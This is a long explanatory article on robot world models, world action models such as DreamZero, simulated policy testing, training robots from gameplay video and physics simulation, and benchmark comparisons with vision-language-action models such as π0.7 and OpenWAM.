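The main danger is that the policy learns the world model's mistakes, as it can in any generated world. *DreamTrue* (2026) describes existing robot world models that turned failed grasps into successes, probably because they were trained on far more successful demonstrations than failures.

*World-VLA-Loop* (2026) proposes a cycle to correct this. The developers train the world model on successes and failures, let the policy practise in it, run the improved policy to collect new successes and failures, and add those to the world model's training data. This should work better than training once, because a changed policy makes new kinds of mistakes that the old recordings don't contain. Practice in a world model therefore reduces the need for robot trials but doesn't remove it.

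### Predicting video and actions together

World action models, which don't search through plans or need a separate world to practise in, start as video models. DreamZero, for example, is based on Wan2.1, a 14-billion-parameter model that turns a still image and a written description into a video. After training on huge amounts of web video, such a model can produce plausible footage of a hand untying a shoelace, but it can't move a robot's fingers.

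NVIDIA adapted it by adding small components that feed in the positions of the robot's joints and read out actions. Ye and colleagues then collected about 500 hours of teleoperation with the AgiBot G1, a mobile two-armed robot, in 22 places, including homes, restaurants and supermarkets. They deliberately favoured variety over repetition. To train the model, they added random noise to the video and actions in stretches of these recordings, then adjusted the model to recover the originals using the earlier frames and the instruction. The finished model turns pure noise into 1.6 seconds of future video and the 48 actions that go with it.

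The previous section split the probability of a future and an action into a policy and a world model. Ye and colleagues split it in the other order:

p(s', a | o, l) = p(s' | o, l) × p(a | o, s')

The first factor predicts video of the scene as the robot carries out the instruction. The second is an inverse dynamics model, which works out the movements that would produce that video. The second factor omits the instruction, l, because Ye and colleagues assume that the video already contains all the information the robot needs from it.

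This order makes DreamZero different from a planner. The planner in the cup example predicted what would happen after each of three pushes. DreamZero predicts one future in which the robot does as it was told, and moves the robot to match. It doesn't compare that future with others, so it has no separate check on whether the predicted movement is a good idea. If the video showed the hand going to the wrong place, the robot's hand went there too, and Ye and colleagues found that most failures came from the video rather than from the step that turns video into actions.

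The quality of the video model therefore matters a lot. In a smaller experiment on easy picking and placing, the 14-billion-parameter version scored 50% for progress and a 5-billion-parameter version only 21%, because the smaller model more often predicted things that made no sense. Variety in the data also mattered, as the larger model scored only 33% when trained on 500 hours of repetitive demonstrations instead of varied ones.

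DreamZero limits accumulating errors by replacing the predicted images in its memory with real camera images after the robot has performed a set of actions. The next prediction then starts from what actually happened, as the planner's did after each push. A mistake can still spoil the current 1.6 seconds, but later predictions don't build on the predicted scene.

Computing time was a harder problem. A simple version on one GPU needed 5.7 seconds to produce 1.6 seconds of movement, so the robot would have spent most of its time waiting. NVIDIA's engineers made it 38 times as fast. They let the robot carry out one set of actions while the model calculated the next, divided the work between two GPUs, reused intermediate results and rounded many numbers to lower precision. They also retrained the model to produce clean actions while the video was still noisy, which cut the noise-removal steps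 from four to one. With only one step, progress on clearing a table fell from 83% to 74%, but without the retraining it would have fallen to 52%.

The result was a new set of actions about every 150 milliseconds, or roughly seven times per second. The motors receive commands from the latest set 30 times per second. This required two GB200s, which are data-centre processors unsuited to a household robot. Many VLAs run more than 20 times per second on consumer hardware.

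Ye and colleagues tested DreamZero in places and with objects that were not in its training data. On ten familiar kinds of task, it made 62.2% progress on average. On ten new tasks, including ironing, painting and untying shoelaces, it averaged 39.5% over 80 attempts. Of the new tasks, it did best at taking a hat off a mannequin, with 85.7%, and it reached 59.2% at shaking hands.

"Progress" is a generous measure because it gives partial credit. A robot that picks up the iron but never irons the shirt has still made some progress. The researchers also trained a version for the Franka arm on the Droid recordings and tested it on 20 new tasks. Progress was 49%, but the robot completed the task in only 9 of 40 attempts, or 22.5%. Someone who wants a robot to do a job will care much more about the completion rate. Still, completing any of these tasks without a demonstration of them is notable.

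Video of people or other robots may also help. The researchers added 12 minutes of video of people performing nine of the new tasks, with no record of actions, and progress on those tasks rose from 38.3% to 54.3%. Twenty minutes of video of a different robot raised it to 55.4%. The standard errors were about 8 to 10 points, so chance could account for much of the gain. In another test, the team used about 30 minutes of recordings to adapt DreamZero to a new two-armed robot, and the model could still follow instructions about objects not in those recordings.

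Ye and colleagues report that DreamZero's memory covers only about six seconds, so a long job would require a separate planner or a much longer memory. They also report that it has trouble with tasks that need precision finer than a centimetre, such as putting a key into a lock, and that it takes a lot of computing power to run.

Later work has made the most progress on speed. *RealtimeWAM* (2026) accelerates two existing world action models and tests them on five real tasks. OpenWAM's average delay fell from 641 to 65 milliseconds, and its success rate rose from 33.6% to 70.8%. FastWAM's delay fell from 211 to 24 milliseconds, and its success rate rose from 35.6% to 52.8%. OpenWAM never managed to pick up a rolling can at its original speed, but succeeded in 32% of attempts when accelerated. Success at hanging up a mug, which stays still, didn't improve. Delay had caused many of these robots'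 failures, which could easily have been mistaken in earlier tests for errors in the model's predictions.

Other developers reduce how much video the robot has to predict. *GlanceWAM* (2026) describes a model in which one part predicts a single image a few seconds ahead, in the background, while another produces new actions every 48 milliseconds. *W2A* (2026) uses the video model only during training, to teach a separate action model. The robot then runs only the action model, an ordinary policy that predicts no video. This policy had a success rate of 95.9% on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks.

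Other steps besides running the model also add delay. *X-World* (2026) reports a cycle of 91 milliseconds on a real robot that relied on a remote GPU. The model took 46 milliseconds, so even an instantaneous model would cut the delay by only about half. Sending data over the network took another 32 milliseconds, and processing the data and controlling the robot took the rest.

### Testing a policy before real trials

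Developers who change a policy need to know whether they have improved it. On real hardware, somebody has to put the objects back after every attempt, and a fair comparison can require hundreds of attempts. Developers can run some of these attempts in a world model instead. They give it a picture of the starting scene, and the policy chooses actions. The world model predicts the resulting images, which the policy uses to choose its next actions. At the end, a judge decides whether the attempt succeeded.

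In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested how far such results can be trusted. They further trained Veo 2, the company's video model, on robot recordings so that it could take a starting image and a series of future robot positions and produce the matching video for all four of the robot's cameras. They then compared its predictions with more than 1,600 real trials, using eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy and five tasks for a two-armed robot.

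In ordinary scenes, the predicted tests ranked the policies correctly. The predicted success rates rose and fell with the real ones but were always too low. A developer could therefore use the system to choose between two policies, but not to estimate how often a robot will succeed.

The researchers next changed the scenes with an image editor. They put a coloured cloth behind the objects, added small or large soft toys as distractions, or replaced the object the robot was supposed to handle. They also recreated these scenes in the real world. For the best policy, the world model correctly predicted that the toys would do the least harm, the cloth more and an unfamiliar object the most. The correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. This is encouraging, but a correlation over so few kinds of change is only a rough guide.

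The study also used mean maximum rank violation to measure how serious the ranking errors were. For each policy, this measure finds the largest difference in real success rate between that policy and any other that the simulator ranked on the wrong side of it. It then averages these differences over all the policies. If a simulator swaps two policies that really succeed 60% and 55% of the time, each contributes 0.05 to the average, but if they succeed 90% and 20% of the time, each contributes 0.70. The score for the changed scenes was 0.06, so the ranking errors were small.

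Perhaps the most useful application is safety testing. Choromanski and colleagues generated scenes containing hazards and watched what the policy did. When told to grab a red block quickly, the predicted robot touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it did so with a pair of scissors lying on the keyboard. The researchers then staged these scenes with real props, and the real robot behaved the same way. Finding the first problem in a prediction avoids the risk of injuring someone in a real test. However, predicted tests can only reveal dangers in scenes that somebody thought to generate, so a clean result doesn't prove that a policy is safe.

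Each test lasted only eight seconds, which limits how much errors accumulate but excludes most household jobs. The model simulated contact poorly, especially with small objects, and in one video a new object appeared out of nowhere while the gripper was handling something else. People still had to watch and score every video.

Studies from 2026 have improved on parts of this. *PlayWorld* reports a correlation of 0.877 between predicted and real success across a varied set of policies, with 20 real and 50 predicted trials for each. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for six policies over 90 sessions each, with the language model GPT-5 as the judge. But its world model only replayed actions that the policies had already chosen. The policies never had to respond to predicted images, so the test leaves out one of the main ways errors can build up. The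 test also can't replace real trials for a new policy if the actions have to come from those trials.

A high correlation can also hide a consistent error. The Veo simulator made policies look worse than they were, whereas *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) describes two world models that made tasks look too easy. In the existing models that *DreamTrue* examined, the predicted success rate was roughly 0.919 times the true rate plus 0.087, which overestimated weak policies the most. A policy that really succeeded 10% of the time would appear to succeed about 18% of the time, while one that succeeded 80% of the time would appear to succeed about 82% of the time. DreamTrue's own model reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, although the "true" rates came from a conventional simulator and not from real robots.

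Computing time also matters in these tests. They don't have to run in real time, but developers want to run thousands of trials, and the easiest way to save time is to remove the noise from each image in fewer steps. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) reports that with only two steps, some world models ranked a policy called Octo above one called OpenVLA, the reverse of their order on the real robot. Models with a compressed image format better suited to prediction kept the right order. A developer who speeds up the tests without checking them against real trials could choose the worse policy.

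## Can video games and simulations teach a robot to act?

Video games and simulations can teach a robot something about how to act, but the evidence is stronger for moving around than for handling objects. Mims's statement that the new models learn from games and simulations fits General Intuition much better than V-JEPA 2-AC or DreamZero, which learned from ordinary video and data from teleoperated robots.

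Video games are simulations designed mainly to be fun, whereas engineers who simulate robots need the forces to be accurate. In many games, a player presses a button to pick up a cup, and the cup attaches to the character's hand. A recording of this doesn't show where to put the fingers or how hard to squeeze.

### Action labels

An action label records what the player did to cause the events in a video, which the video alone may not show. Suppose a character slides towards the edge of a cliff. The player may be pushing the joystick forward, or the character may be slipping on ice while the player pulls back. For a second or so, the two videos could look the same. A model trained only on the video can learn that characters in this position tend to go over the edge. To learn how to stay on the cliff, it also needs to know which command accompanied each movement. *Cosmos 3* (2026), NVIDIA's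 technical report on its Cosmos 3 world models, makes the same argument about robots, because one starting image can lead to many different results depending on the command.

OpenAI found a way to supply missing labels using Minecraft. For *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) hired contractors to play the game while software recorded their keypresses and mouse movements. They trained a model on 1,962 hours of these recordings to infer a player's actions from video. The model then labelled about 70,000 hours of internet video, or about 36 hours for each hour of recorded play.

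The labelling model is an inverse dynamics model. In symbols, it differs from a policy as follows:

policy: π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ)

labelling model: p(aₜ | o₁, …, o_T)

Here aₜ is the action at moment t, oₜ is the image at that moment and o_T is the last image in the clip. The policy receives only the images up to moment t, while the labelling model receives the whole clip. If a Minecraft player is standing in front of a tree, the policy must predict whether the player will chop it, walk around it or turn back. The labelling model can use later images, in which cracks spread across the trunk, to infer that the player was holding down the attack button.

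Seeing what happens next makes it much easier to infer a player's actions. Baker and colleagues found that the labelling model needed roughly a hundredth as much data as a policy trained to copy the same players. It got 90.6% of keypresses right on recordings held back for testing, and 100 hours of labelled play were enough to train a fairly accurate version. *D2E* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2025), a later study of several games, directly measured how much later video helps. Its labelling model's keyboard accuracy rose from 39% with no video after the present moment to 73% with a tenth of a second of it.

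OpenAI's researchers started with about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video and removed sections with watermarks, players' faces or the wrong game mode, leaving 70,000 hours. They trained a policy to copy the actions inferred from the video, a method called behavioural cloning. The policy learned to cut down trees and make planks, which would have been almost impossible to learn from scratch by trial and error. Collecting one log takes about 60 attack commands in a row, so a policy that attacked at random half the time would have a 1 in 2^60 chance of doing it, or about one in a billion billion.

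Still, the policy made only 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, while the contractors made 5.44. Copying other people's play gave the policy a good starting point, but it learned to make diamond tools only after further training by reinforcement learning in the game.

Some players label their own videos by adding a small picture of a game controller whose buttons light up as they press them. For *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) collected 71,000 hours of these videos and trained a model to read the pictures. It identified the state of the buttons correctly in 96% of frames, though joystick positions were harder. The NVIDIA-led team kept about 40,000 hours, from more than 1,000 games, in which players were pressing something at least half the time. They covered up the controller before training a game-playing policy on the videos, because the policy could otherwise have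 read the button presses off the screen instead of learning to play.

### General Intuition's method and its robot

Medal's clips record which button a player pressed and when, according to The Robot Report's *General Intuition raises $320M to use video game data to train robots* (2026), so General Intuition does not need to infer actions. Medal, its sister company, has more than 17 million monthly players and is on track to receive 3 billion clips a year, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *General Intuition raises $220m at $6.2bn valuation, trains AI on gameplay clips* (2026). If the average clip lasted 30 seconds, that would be 25 million hours a year, more than 350 times as much as OpenAI's labelled Minecraft video.

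Chief executive Pim de Witte told GamesBeat that games also contain spatial information missing from ordinary video. A player who moves the mouse to look around is in effect moving their eyes, so the recording shows where the player chose to look, which a camera on someone's forehead would miss. The argument is reasonable for exploring a building, but mouse movements reveal little about how a hand should close around a cup.

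GamesBeat also asked whether the clips are skewed because players upload their victories. De Witte called this a shallow objection and said the company has access to all sorts of data. The objection deserves a fuller answer, because *DreamTrue* reported that world models trained mostly on successful demonstrations can depict failed grasps as successful, and training on highlights could cause a similar problem. But a spectacular failure also makes a good clip, so Medal's collection may be less one-sided than it sounds.

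According to i-SCOOP's *General Intuition bets billions that video games can teach AI to act*, the company's agents first learn to predict players' actions and can then practise in its world models, which the team calls the gym. De Witte puts the amount of data needed at a tenth to a hundredth of that for the largest language models.

One of General Intuition's world models, MIRA, is public. The company built it with the French laboratory Kyutai and the games company Epic Games. MIRA simulates matches of the car-football game *Rocket League* at 20 frames per second and responds to key presses from up to four players. It learned from 10,000 hours of matches played by publicly available bots, not from Medal's human players.

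The main evidence that this approach works on a robot is a demonstration in the company's office, where the model controlled a large four-legged robot after fine-tuning on eight minutes of real-world robot data. According to Silicon Canals, the robot used only its front camera while people walked through the office and put new objects in its way. i-SCOOP adds that the company had collected that data on the street, so the office was a new setting, and that the robot occasionally clipped a chair leg or a bin. The same underlying model was playing a game similar to *Fortnite* on a nearby screen.

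Eight minutes of data is very little, and a change from street to office is a fair test of whether the model had just memorised its surroundings. But the eight-minute figure doesn't show how well the robot performed. Neither i-SCOOP nor GamesBeat gives a distance covered, a number of collisions or a success rate, and neither reports a test of the robot by anyone outside the company. De Witte told GamesBeat that transfer to real robots came "much faster" than expected, but that isn't a measurement. A TechCrunch reporter tested the company's simulated environment, though not the robot, by walking into its virtual walls, which stayed solid.

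The robot was also exploring with no destination, so it had little chance of failing. Nobody asked it to do a specific task, such as finding the kitchen or bringing back a cup, so the demonstration doesn't test Mims's claim that the models can act on simple instructions.

It's also unclear how much of the walking the model did. De Witte says it works on "anything that you can control using a game controller". This suggests that the model sent commands such as "forward" and "turn left", while the robot's own software moved its legs. The model's task would then be very similar to steering a character in a game, which would help explain why eight minutes were enough. It's less obvious how a gamepad would control a robot arm with ten fingertip sensors.

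The most useful missing experiment would be to fine-tune an otherwise identical model, without the game training, on the same eight minutes and count collisions for both. If the second robot did nearly as well, the games would have contributed little. The company could run this test without publishing the model or the clips. Takahashi (2026), in *General Intuition raises another $220M at $6.2B valuation for training models*, reported in September that the company was starting to make its models available, so outsiders may soon be able to run such tests.

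### Published tests of transfer

Choi and colleagues did run this kind of comparison. For their project D2E, short for "desktop to embodied AI", they recorded the screens, keyboards and mice of people playing 31 games. Fourteen people produced 335 hours of recordings in a month. The researchers point out that 50 people at 13 institutions took a year to collect a comparable amount of data for Droid, the robot dataset used for V-JEPA 2-AC.

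They started from a small image-and-text model with about a billion parameters. They trained one version directly on robot tasks. They first trained a second version on 259 hours of the game recordings, and a third on those recordings plus more than 1,000 hours of YouTube gameplay with inferred labels. The table gives their success rates.

| Test | No game training | Recorded labels | Recorded and inferred labels |
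|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO (simulated handling) | 84.8% | 96.6% | 92.2% |
| Meta-World (simulated handling) | 19.9% | 25.0% | 24.8% |
| CANVAS (simulated navigation) | 75.3% | 75.3% | 83.3% |
| Picking and placing a cube with a real arm | 70% | 80% | 80% |

The LIBERO result is surprisingly good. Most of the gain came from the longest tasks, where success rose from 54.2% to 93.6%. This is hard to explain as a transfer of hand movements, because a mouse and a gripper move differently. Choi and colleagues suggest that games train a model to connect visual input with the next action over long sequences of decisions.

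The inferred labels improved navigation by eight points but made LIBERO performance worse. Choi and colleagues think precise human data matters more than quantity for handling objects. This seems plausible, because their labelling model's keyboard accuracy was only 48% and 28% on two games it had never seen, before any adaptation. A policy can learn the general idea of going around a tree from rough labels, but they are much less useful for learning when to close a gripper.

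The test on a real robot arm was very small. Each version made 30 attempts at one task after training on 208 demonstrations of it, so the difference between 70% and 80% is three successes, which could easily be due to chance. The paper therefore has much weaker evidence for its claim of effective transfer to real hardware than for its simulated results.

A follow-up, *Game-Enhanced Embodied Learning with Event and Foresight Pretraining* (Shan, Jin and colleagues, 2026), found a smaller benefit. The researchers used 223 hours of the D2E recordings, from 20 games, to train an existing robot model to predict a player's next second of keypresses and mouse movements, along with the video of that second. They then fine-tuned the model on robot demonstrations. It succeeded in 90.55% of 2,000 attempts on LIBERO, compared with 85.90% of 2,000 for the same model without the game training.

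Results varied widely across tasks. Performance improved on 24 of the 40, fell on 10 and stayed the same on 6. The game-trained version put two mugs on their plates in 30 of 50 attempts, up from 14, but put soup and tomato sauce in a basket in only 24, down from 42. Shan and colleagues don't know why. They also acknowledge that the game-trained version had more training, so any extra data might have produced some of the gain. The same objection applies to D2E. A fairer comparison would give the other version the same amount of extra training on something else, such as ordinary video.

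NitroGen tests transfer from one game to another, which is easier than transfer from games to robots. Magne and colleagues trained a model without one game, fine-tuned it on that game, and compared it with a model of the same design trained only on that game. The fine-tuned model did better by an average of 10% in a top-down dungeon game and 25% in a three-dimensional action role-playing game. These are relative gains, so a 10% improvement could mean a rise from 50% to 55%.

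With 30 hours of data from the role-playing game, earlier training on other games improved success by 52% in combat and 25% in navigation, which are skills many games share, but by only 5% on tasks specific to that game. Folding a towel is closer to the game-specific tasks, since very few games involve it. Magne and colleagues say that games with complex manipulation are underrepresented in their data.

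NitroGen also has no robot results. It can't follow instructions in words, and the researchers paused each game while the model computed its next move. A robot can't pause the world around it. However, the team adapted NitroGen's design from GR00T N1, NVIDIA's model for humanoid robots, by removing the parts that handle language and the state of the robot's body.

Developers can also design a game to supply the information that ordinary games lack. *From Gameplay to Policy* (Ma, 2026) describes a virtual-reality kitchen in which people handle objects with their own movements. The system extracts where people touch an object and what state they leave it in, such as a pan on a stove, rather than copying their hand movements onto a gripper of a different shape. With a handful of demonstrations on the target robot, this raised average success by 10 percentage points in simulation and 18.3 points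 on real robots. This is the best evidence here that play can help a real robot handle objects, though the players were in a purpose-built kitchen, not on Medal.

### Physics simulators

Many times per simulated second, a hand-built physics simulator adds up the forces on each object, updates its speed and position, and checks which objects are touching. This is simple and very accurate for a plate falling through the air, but it gets harder when the plate lands.

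Many simulators treat contact as if a stiff spring were pushing the two surfaces apart:

F = k × d

When a simulation models contact as a spring, the force equals the spring's stiffness multiplied by how far the surfaces overlap. If the stiffness is 10,000 newtons per metre, an error of one millimetre in an object's position changes the force by 10 newtons, which is more than three times the weight of a 300-gram mug (about 2.9 newtons).

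Friction causes trouble too. Two fingers squeezing the sides of a mug will hold it only if

2 × μ × N ≥ W

where N is the force from each finger, W is the mug's weight and μ (mu) describes how well the fingers grip. Suppose an engineer sets μ to 0.5. A policy that learns to squeeze with 3.5 newtons will hold the simulated mug, because friction can support 3.5 newtons. If the real mug is wet and μ is only 0.3, friction can support just 2.1 newtons and the mug falls. This loss of performance between a simulation and a real robot is the sim-to-real gap. It has other causes as well, including unrealistic images, worn motors and delays between a command and the movement.

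Measuring everything more carefully helps, but nobody can measure every mug in advance. The usual alternative is to randomise the simulation. Before each attempt, the program picks new values for friction, weight, lighting, delays and so on, and training looks for the policy with the best average result:

maximise over π: E[R(π, ξ)], with ξ drawn from D

Here ξ (xi) is one set of simulator settings, D is the range the program draws them from, R is the reward for an attempt and E is the average. If real-world conditions fall within D, the policy has probably practised in similar ones.

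Randomising friction can teach a robot to grip too hard. If μ can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, the robot must squeeze with about 7.4 newtons to hold the mug every time, which may be fine for china but will crush a paper cup. A policy that detects when an object starts to slip could use a lighter grip and tighten it when necessary, but then the simulator must also reproduce touch. Randomisation also can't make up for something the simulator leaves out. If the simulated tomatoes are rigid, varying their weight and colour won't teach a robot that real ones bruise.

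These problems are milder for walking, which is the main reason walking has transferred better from simulation to real robots. Engineers know the robot's weight, shape and motors, which change little from room to room. The main contacts to simulate are between the robot's feet and mostly solid ground. The 10-newton error that would send a mug flying is only about 3% of the weight of a 30-kilogram robot, and if a foot lands a centimetre off target, the robot can correct with the next step. It can also keep its balance by sensing the tilt of its body and the angles of its joints, which are much easier to simulate than a camera image of a cluttered kitchen.

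A robot hand has few of these advantages. Each new object has its own weight, shape and surface, and the fingers often hide the point of contact from the camera. An error of one centimetre can make the hand miss a handle. Soft fingertips and soft objects add to the difficulty because the simulator has to work out how both bend.

Simulation can still teach a real arm to handle simple objects. In November, Ai2, an American research institute, released a simulated world called ToyBlocks in which robots practise with blocks. Models trained only in that world carried out single actions on a real arm in 81% of trials, according to Ai2's figures in WATTBA's *Ai2 geeft open oefenwereld voor robots vrij* (2026). That is a good result, but blocks are among the easiest objects to simulate, and most jobs involve more than one action. If every action had an independent 81% chance of success, a robot would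 complete five in a row only about 35% of the time.

### The data behind Cosmos 3

Developers usually train large robot models on a mix of simulation and other data. *GR00T N1* (2025) describes the training data for NVIDIA's humanoid model as a pyramid, with web data and videos of people at the base, data from physics simulations and other AI models in the middle, and recordings from real robots at the top. For videos without action labels, the developers used an inverse dynamics model to infer the actions, as OpenAI had done for Minecraft.

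Robot data can be a small part of such a mixture, as it is in Cosmos 3. The part of the model that generates images and video first learned from 767 million images and 347.7 million video clips. NVIDIA made the clips from 3 billion source videos by cutting long ones where the scene changed and removing duplicates and poor footage. At this stage, the model learned to generate pictures, video and sound, but not actions.

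Actions came later, in 8.4 million recorded episodes lasting 61,300 hours in total. Most of these were not recordings of robots.

| Source | Hours | Share of total | What counts as the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| People working with their hands, filmed from the head | 41,300 | 67.4% | Movements of the head, wrists and fingertips |
| Driving | 10,000 | 16.3% | Movement of the car |
| Robots | 5,400 | 8.7% | Movements of the robot's arm and gripper |
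| Moving cameras | 4,600 | 7.5% | Movement of the camera |

Robots account for about 517,000 of the 8.4 million episodes, or 6%, and more than 80% of the robot hours come from AgiBot machines. Software inferred the action labels for the camera recordings by estimating the camera's path from ordinary video. The largest group shows people working with their hands, including the contact with real objects that most video games lack. Its labels describe positions but not forces, so they don't record how hard anyone squeezed.

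Gameplay is not one of the four sources of action data. Language played a considerable part, because NVIDIA built the two released sizes of Cosmos 3 from Qwen3-VL, an existing model of images and text. Simulation also contributed, through five synthetic collections that NVIDIA made to show colliding and bending objects, robots at work, traffic, moving people, and forklifts operating near warehouse staff. NVIDIA added them because such scenes are rare in ordinary video and the model often handled them badly.

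## How well do these robots work, and do language-based models do as well?

In their developers' own tests, the best robot models often succeed more than 90% of the time at jobs they have trained for. They do worse in unfamiliar conditions. In one hard set of real-world tasks, the top model succeeded in only about a quarter of its attempts. Mims's phrase "in some circumstances" is therefore fair. A language-based model needs a lot of extra training before it can control a robot well, but with that training it can do about as well as a model built on video. The idea that physical work needs a different kind of model from a language model is therefore only half right.

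### How a vision-language-action model works

The main rival to the world action model is the vision-language-action model, or VLA. Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, announced a VLA called π0.7 in April 2026. The company built it on Gemma 3, a Google model with 4 billion parameters that takes in images and text. Such a model may identify a fridge and list milk among its likely contents, but it can't open the door. The company added a smaller network of 860 million parameters, called an action expert, to produce the movements (Ai, Amin and colleagues, *π0.7*, 2026).

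Suppose someone tells the robot to clean the kitchen.

1. A planner with the same design as π0.7 breaks the job into short instructions, such as "open the fridge door". A person can also give these instructions.
2. The Gemma-based part of π0.7 takes in the instruction, the positions of the robot's joints and the images from up to four cameras. It also receives earlier images, taken a second apart, as a short memory.
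3. The action expert uses the result to plan 50 steps of movement. It begins with random numbers and removes the noise in five passes.
4. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 steps. Most of the company's robots run at 50 steps per second, so this takes 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. Meanwhile the model calculates the next 50 steps from newer images.

As with generated video, removing noise step by step lets the model produce one possibility instead of an average of several. If half the demonstrators reached around the left side of a cup and half around the right, the average path would run straight into the cup.

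During training, the developers look for the parameters θ (theta) that

maximise E[log π_θ(aₜ, …, aₜ₊H | oₜ₋T, …, oₜ, C)]

The a's are the next movements in a recording, the o's are the recent observations, and C is the instruction plus any other context. E is the average over all the recordings. Training makes the model assign higher probability to the recorded movements. The formula doesn't require the model to predict the next image, which is the main difference from DreamZero. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, reports the resulting objection that a VLA learns about physics only from robot actions, because its earlier training covered language and the meaning of objects.

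This leading robot model is trained partly by something very close to next-word prediction, the method that experts doubted would work for a warehouse robot. Ai and colleagues convert movements into tokens, the units that a language model predicts, and train the Gemma-based part to predict them. They also keep the action expert's errors from changing that part, because training is steadier when it relies on predicting tokens.

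π0.7 also learns from bad examples. Its training data includes failed attempts and clumsy demonstrations, along with labels for the speed of each attempt, its quality from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When the robot is working, the developers ask for quality 5, no mistakes and a fast pace. To test this, the researchers trained eight versions of the model on laundry recordings, using the best 30%, 50%, 80% or all of the data, with and without the labels. With labels, the model kept improving as they added worse data. Without them, more data could make it worse.

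### The world model inside π0.7

π0.7 can also use a world model. An instruction such as "open the fridge door" doesn't specify where to grip the handle, so a second model can draw a picture of how the scene should look when the step is complete. It draws one for each of up to three camera views. The robot gets new pictures when the instruction changes or after four seconds, whichever comes first. Ai and colleagues call this world model "lightweight", although they built it from an image generator with 14 billion parameters, nearly three times as many as π0.7 itself.

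This makes π0.7's method similar to DreamZero's. The image generator predicts the result of following an instruction, p(s' | o, l), and π0.7 then has to find the movements that produce that result. Ai and colleagues compare this second step to inverse dynamics. Language-based models and world models are therefore much less clearly separated than Mims's contrast suggests.

The pictures made little difference to short new tasks, such as wiping a pair of headphones, but they helped with unusual instructions, such as picking up "the object I would use to eat soup". They were critical in a test that asked the robot to move food from the microwave to the fridge. The training data only showed food moving from the fridge to the microwave, and without the pictures π0.7 had trouble departing from that pattern. A world model seems to help most when the robot has to do something that its training data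 didn't show.

### What π0.7 can do

According to Ai and colleagues, π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training data and 60–80% of the time on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. On familiar tasks, including making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes, it matched earlier versions that the company had tuned separately for each job, and it folded more laundry and assembled more boxes per hour. Its training data included recordings of those specialised versions at work, which gave it an advantage.

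In the most impressive test, π0.7 had to fold a shirt with two UR5e arms, which are large industrial machines. Physical Intelligence had collected its laundry recordings mostly on a much smaller robot and had none from the UR5e. π0.7 succeeded 80% of the time. Ten teleoperators, who averaged 375 hours of practice at steering robots but had also never folded a shirt with the UR5e, succeeded 80.6% of the time. This is a good result, but the teleoperators were making their first attempts through an awkward remote control, so it doesn't show that π0.7 folds shirts as well as a person does by hand.

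Longer jobs were harder. Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π0.7* (2026), describes a robot that was told to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. After a few false starts, it did only part of the job. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. The company then trained the planner on those spoken instructions, and the robot could do the job alone. Teaching a task this way takes little effort because nobody has to steer the arm, but it still requires someone who knows how the air fryer works.

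It's hard to say how new the air fryer task was. After a long search, the company found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer and some related recordings in Droid, the public dataset. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say for certain which tasks are unseen in such a large collection. The 60–80% figure may therefore include tasks that were only partly new.

When the researchers removed the most varied fifth of the robot data, performance on new tasks fell much further than when they removed a random fifth. Ye and colleagues found the same thing with DreamZero, so variety in robot data seems to matter whatever the model's design.

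Physical Intelligence ran all of these tests itself, but there is some outside evidence. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* interviews the creator of a set of household challenges that robots beat within months. He had expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force, but Physical Intelligence's robots did both using only cameras. "I wildly underestimated what's possible with vision-only and simple manipulators," he said. He added that a person first steers the robot through the task hundreds of times.

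Other companies are also using the models in their work. In October, Physical Intelligence began a trial service that lets them fine-tune its latest models on their own recordings. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a wheel loader in Utah that fills a dump truck with nobody in the cab, as part of a commercial job. Another customer, Almond, spent four days improving a model for smoothing the edges of parts for its own robots. Some users had trouble with network connections because the models run on remote computers. These are selected successes, but they are stronger evidence than a laboratory demonstration because a customer needs the work done.

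### World action models against VLAs on real robots

A fair comparison would use the same robot and tasks, and give both models equal amounts of data and computing. Matching the robot and tasks is much easier than matching the data and computing, and *OpenWAM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did the easier part. The team, from universities in Singapore and China, built a world action model, OpenWAM-α, from a 5-billion-parameter video model and a 1-billion-parameter action network. They trained it on about 6,400 hours of recordings of people and robots, then compared it with π0.5, a VLA two generations older than π0.7.

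Each model controlled a Franka arm in 20 attempts at each of six tasks, including stacking wooden blocks, putting a chilli in a drawer and hanging an object on a cup. OpenWAM-α succeeded in 99 of 120 attempts (82.5%). LingBot-VA, another world action model, succeeded in 93 (77.5%), and π0.5 in 66 (55%). The gap between the two world action models could easily be chance, but the gap between them and π0.5 is too large to be chance.

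The team also entered OpenWAM-α in RoboDojo, a shared benchmark with its own robots and 18 two-arm tasks. Its RoboDojo results deserve more weight than the Franka results because developers have less freedom to choose tests that suit their model.

| Model in the RoboDojo test | Progress score | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenWAM-α | 37.6 | 24.4% |
| π0.5 | 22.9 | 12.8% |
| InternVLA-A1 | 12.0 | 7.2% |
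| GalaxeaVLA | 9.0 | 4.4% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 7.9 | 3.9% |
| X-VLA | 7.6 | 3.3% |

OpenWAM-α came first, but it failed about three times out of four. It succeeded every time at storing an object in a safe and stacking bowls, but never completed seven of the other tasks, including making bread, plugging in a charger and hanging up mugs. The success rates are all multiples of 10%, which suggests ten attempts per task. If so, the safe and the bowls account for 12 of its 21 extra successes over π0.5, so its lead depends heavily on which tasks the benchmark includes.

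In another experiment, the researchers fitted the robot with a many-jointed hand that was not in OpenWAM-α's general training data, then fine-tuned the model for it. In familiar conditions, OpenWAM-α collected shuttlecocks in 6 of 10 attempts and π0.5 in 2 of 10. When the researchers changed the conditions, the two models performed about equally well, with OpenWAM-α succeeding in 4 of 15 attempts and π0.5 in 3 of 15.

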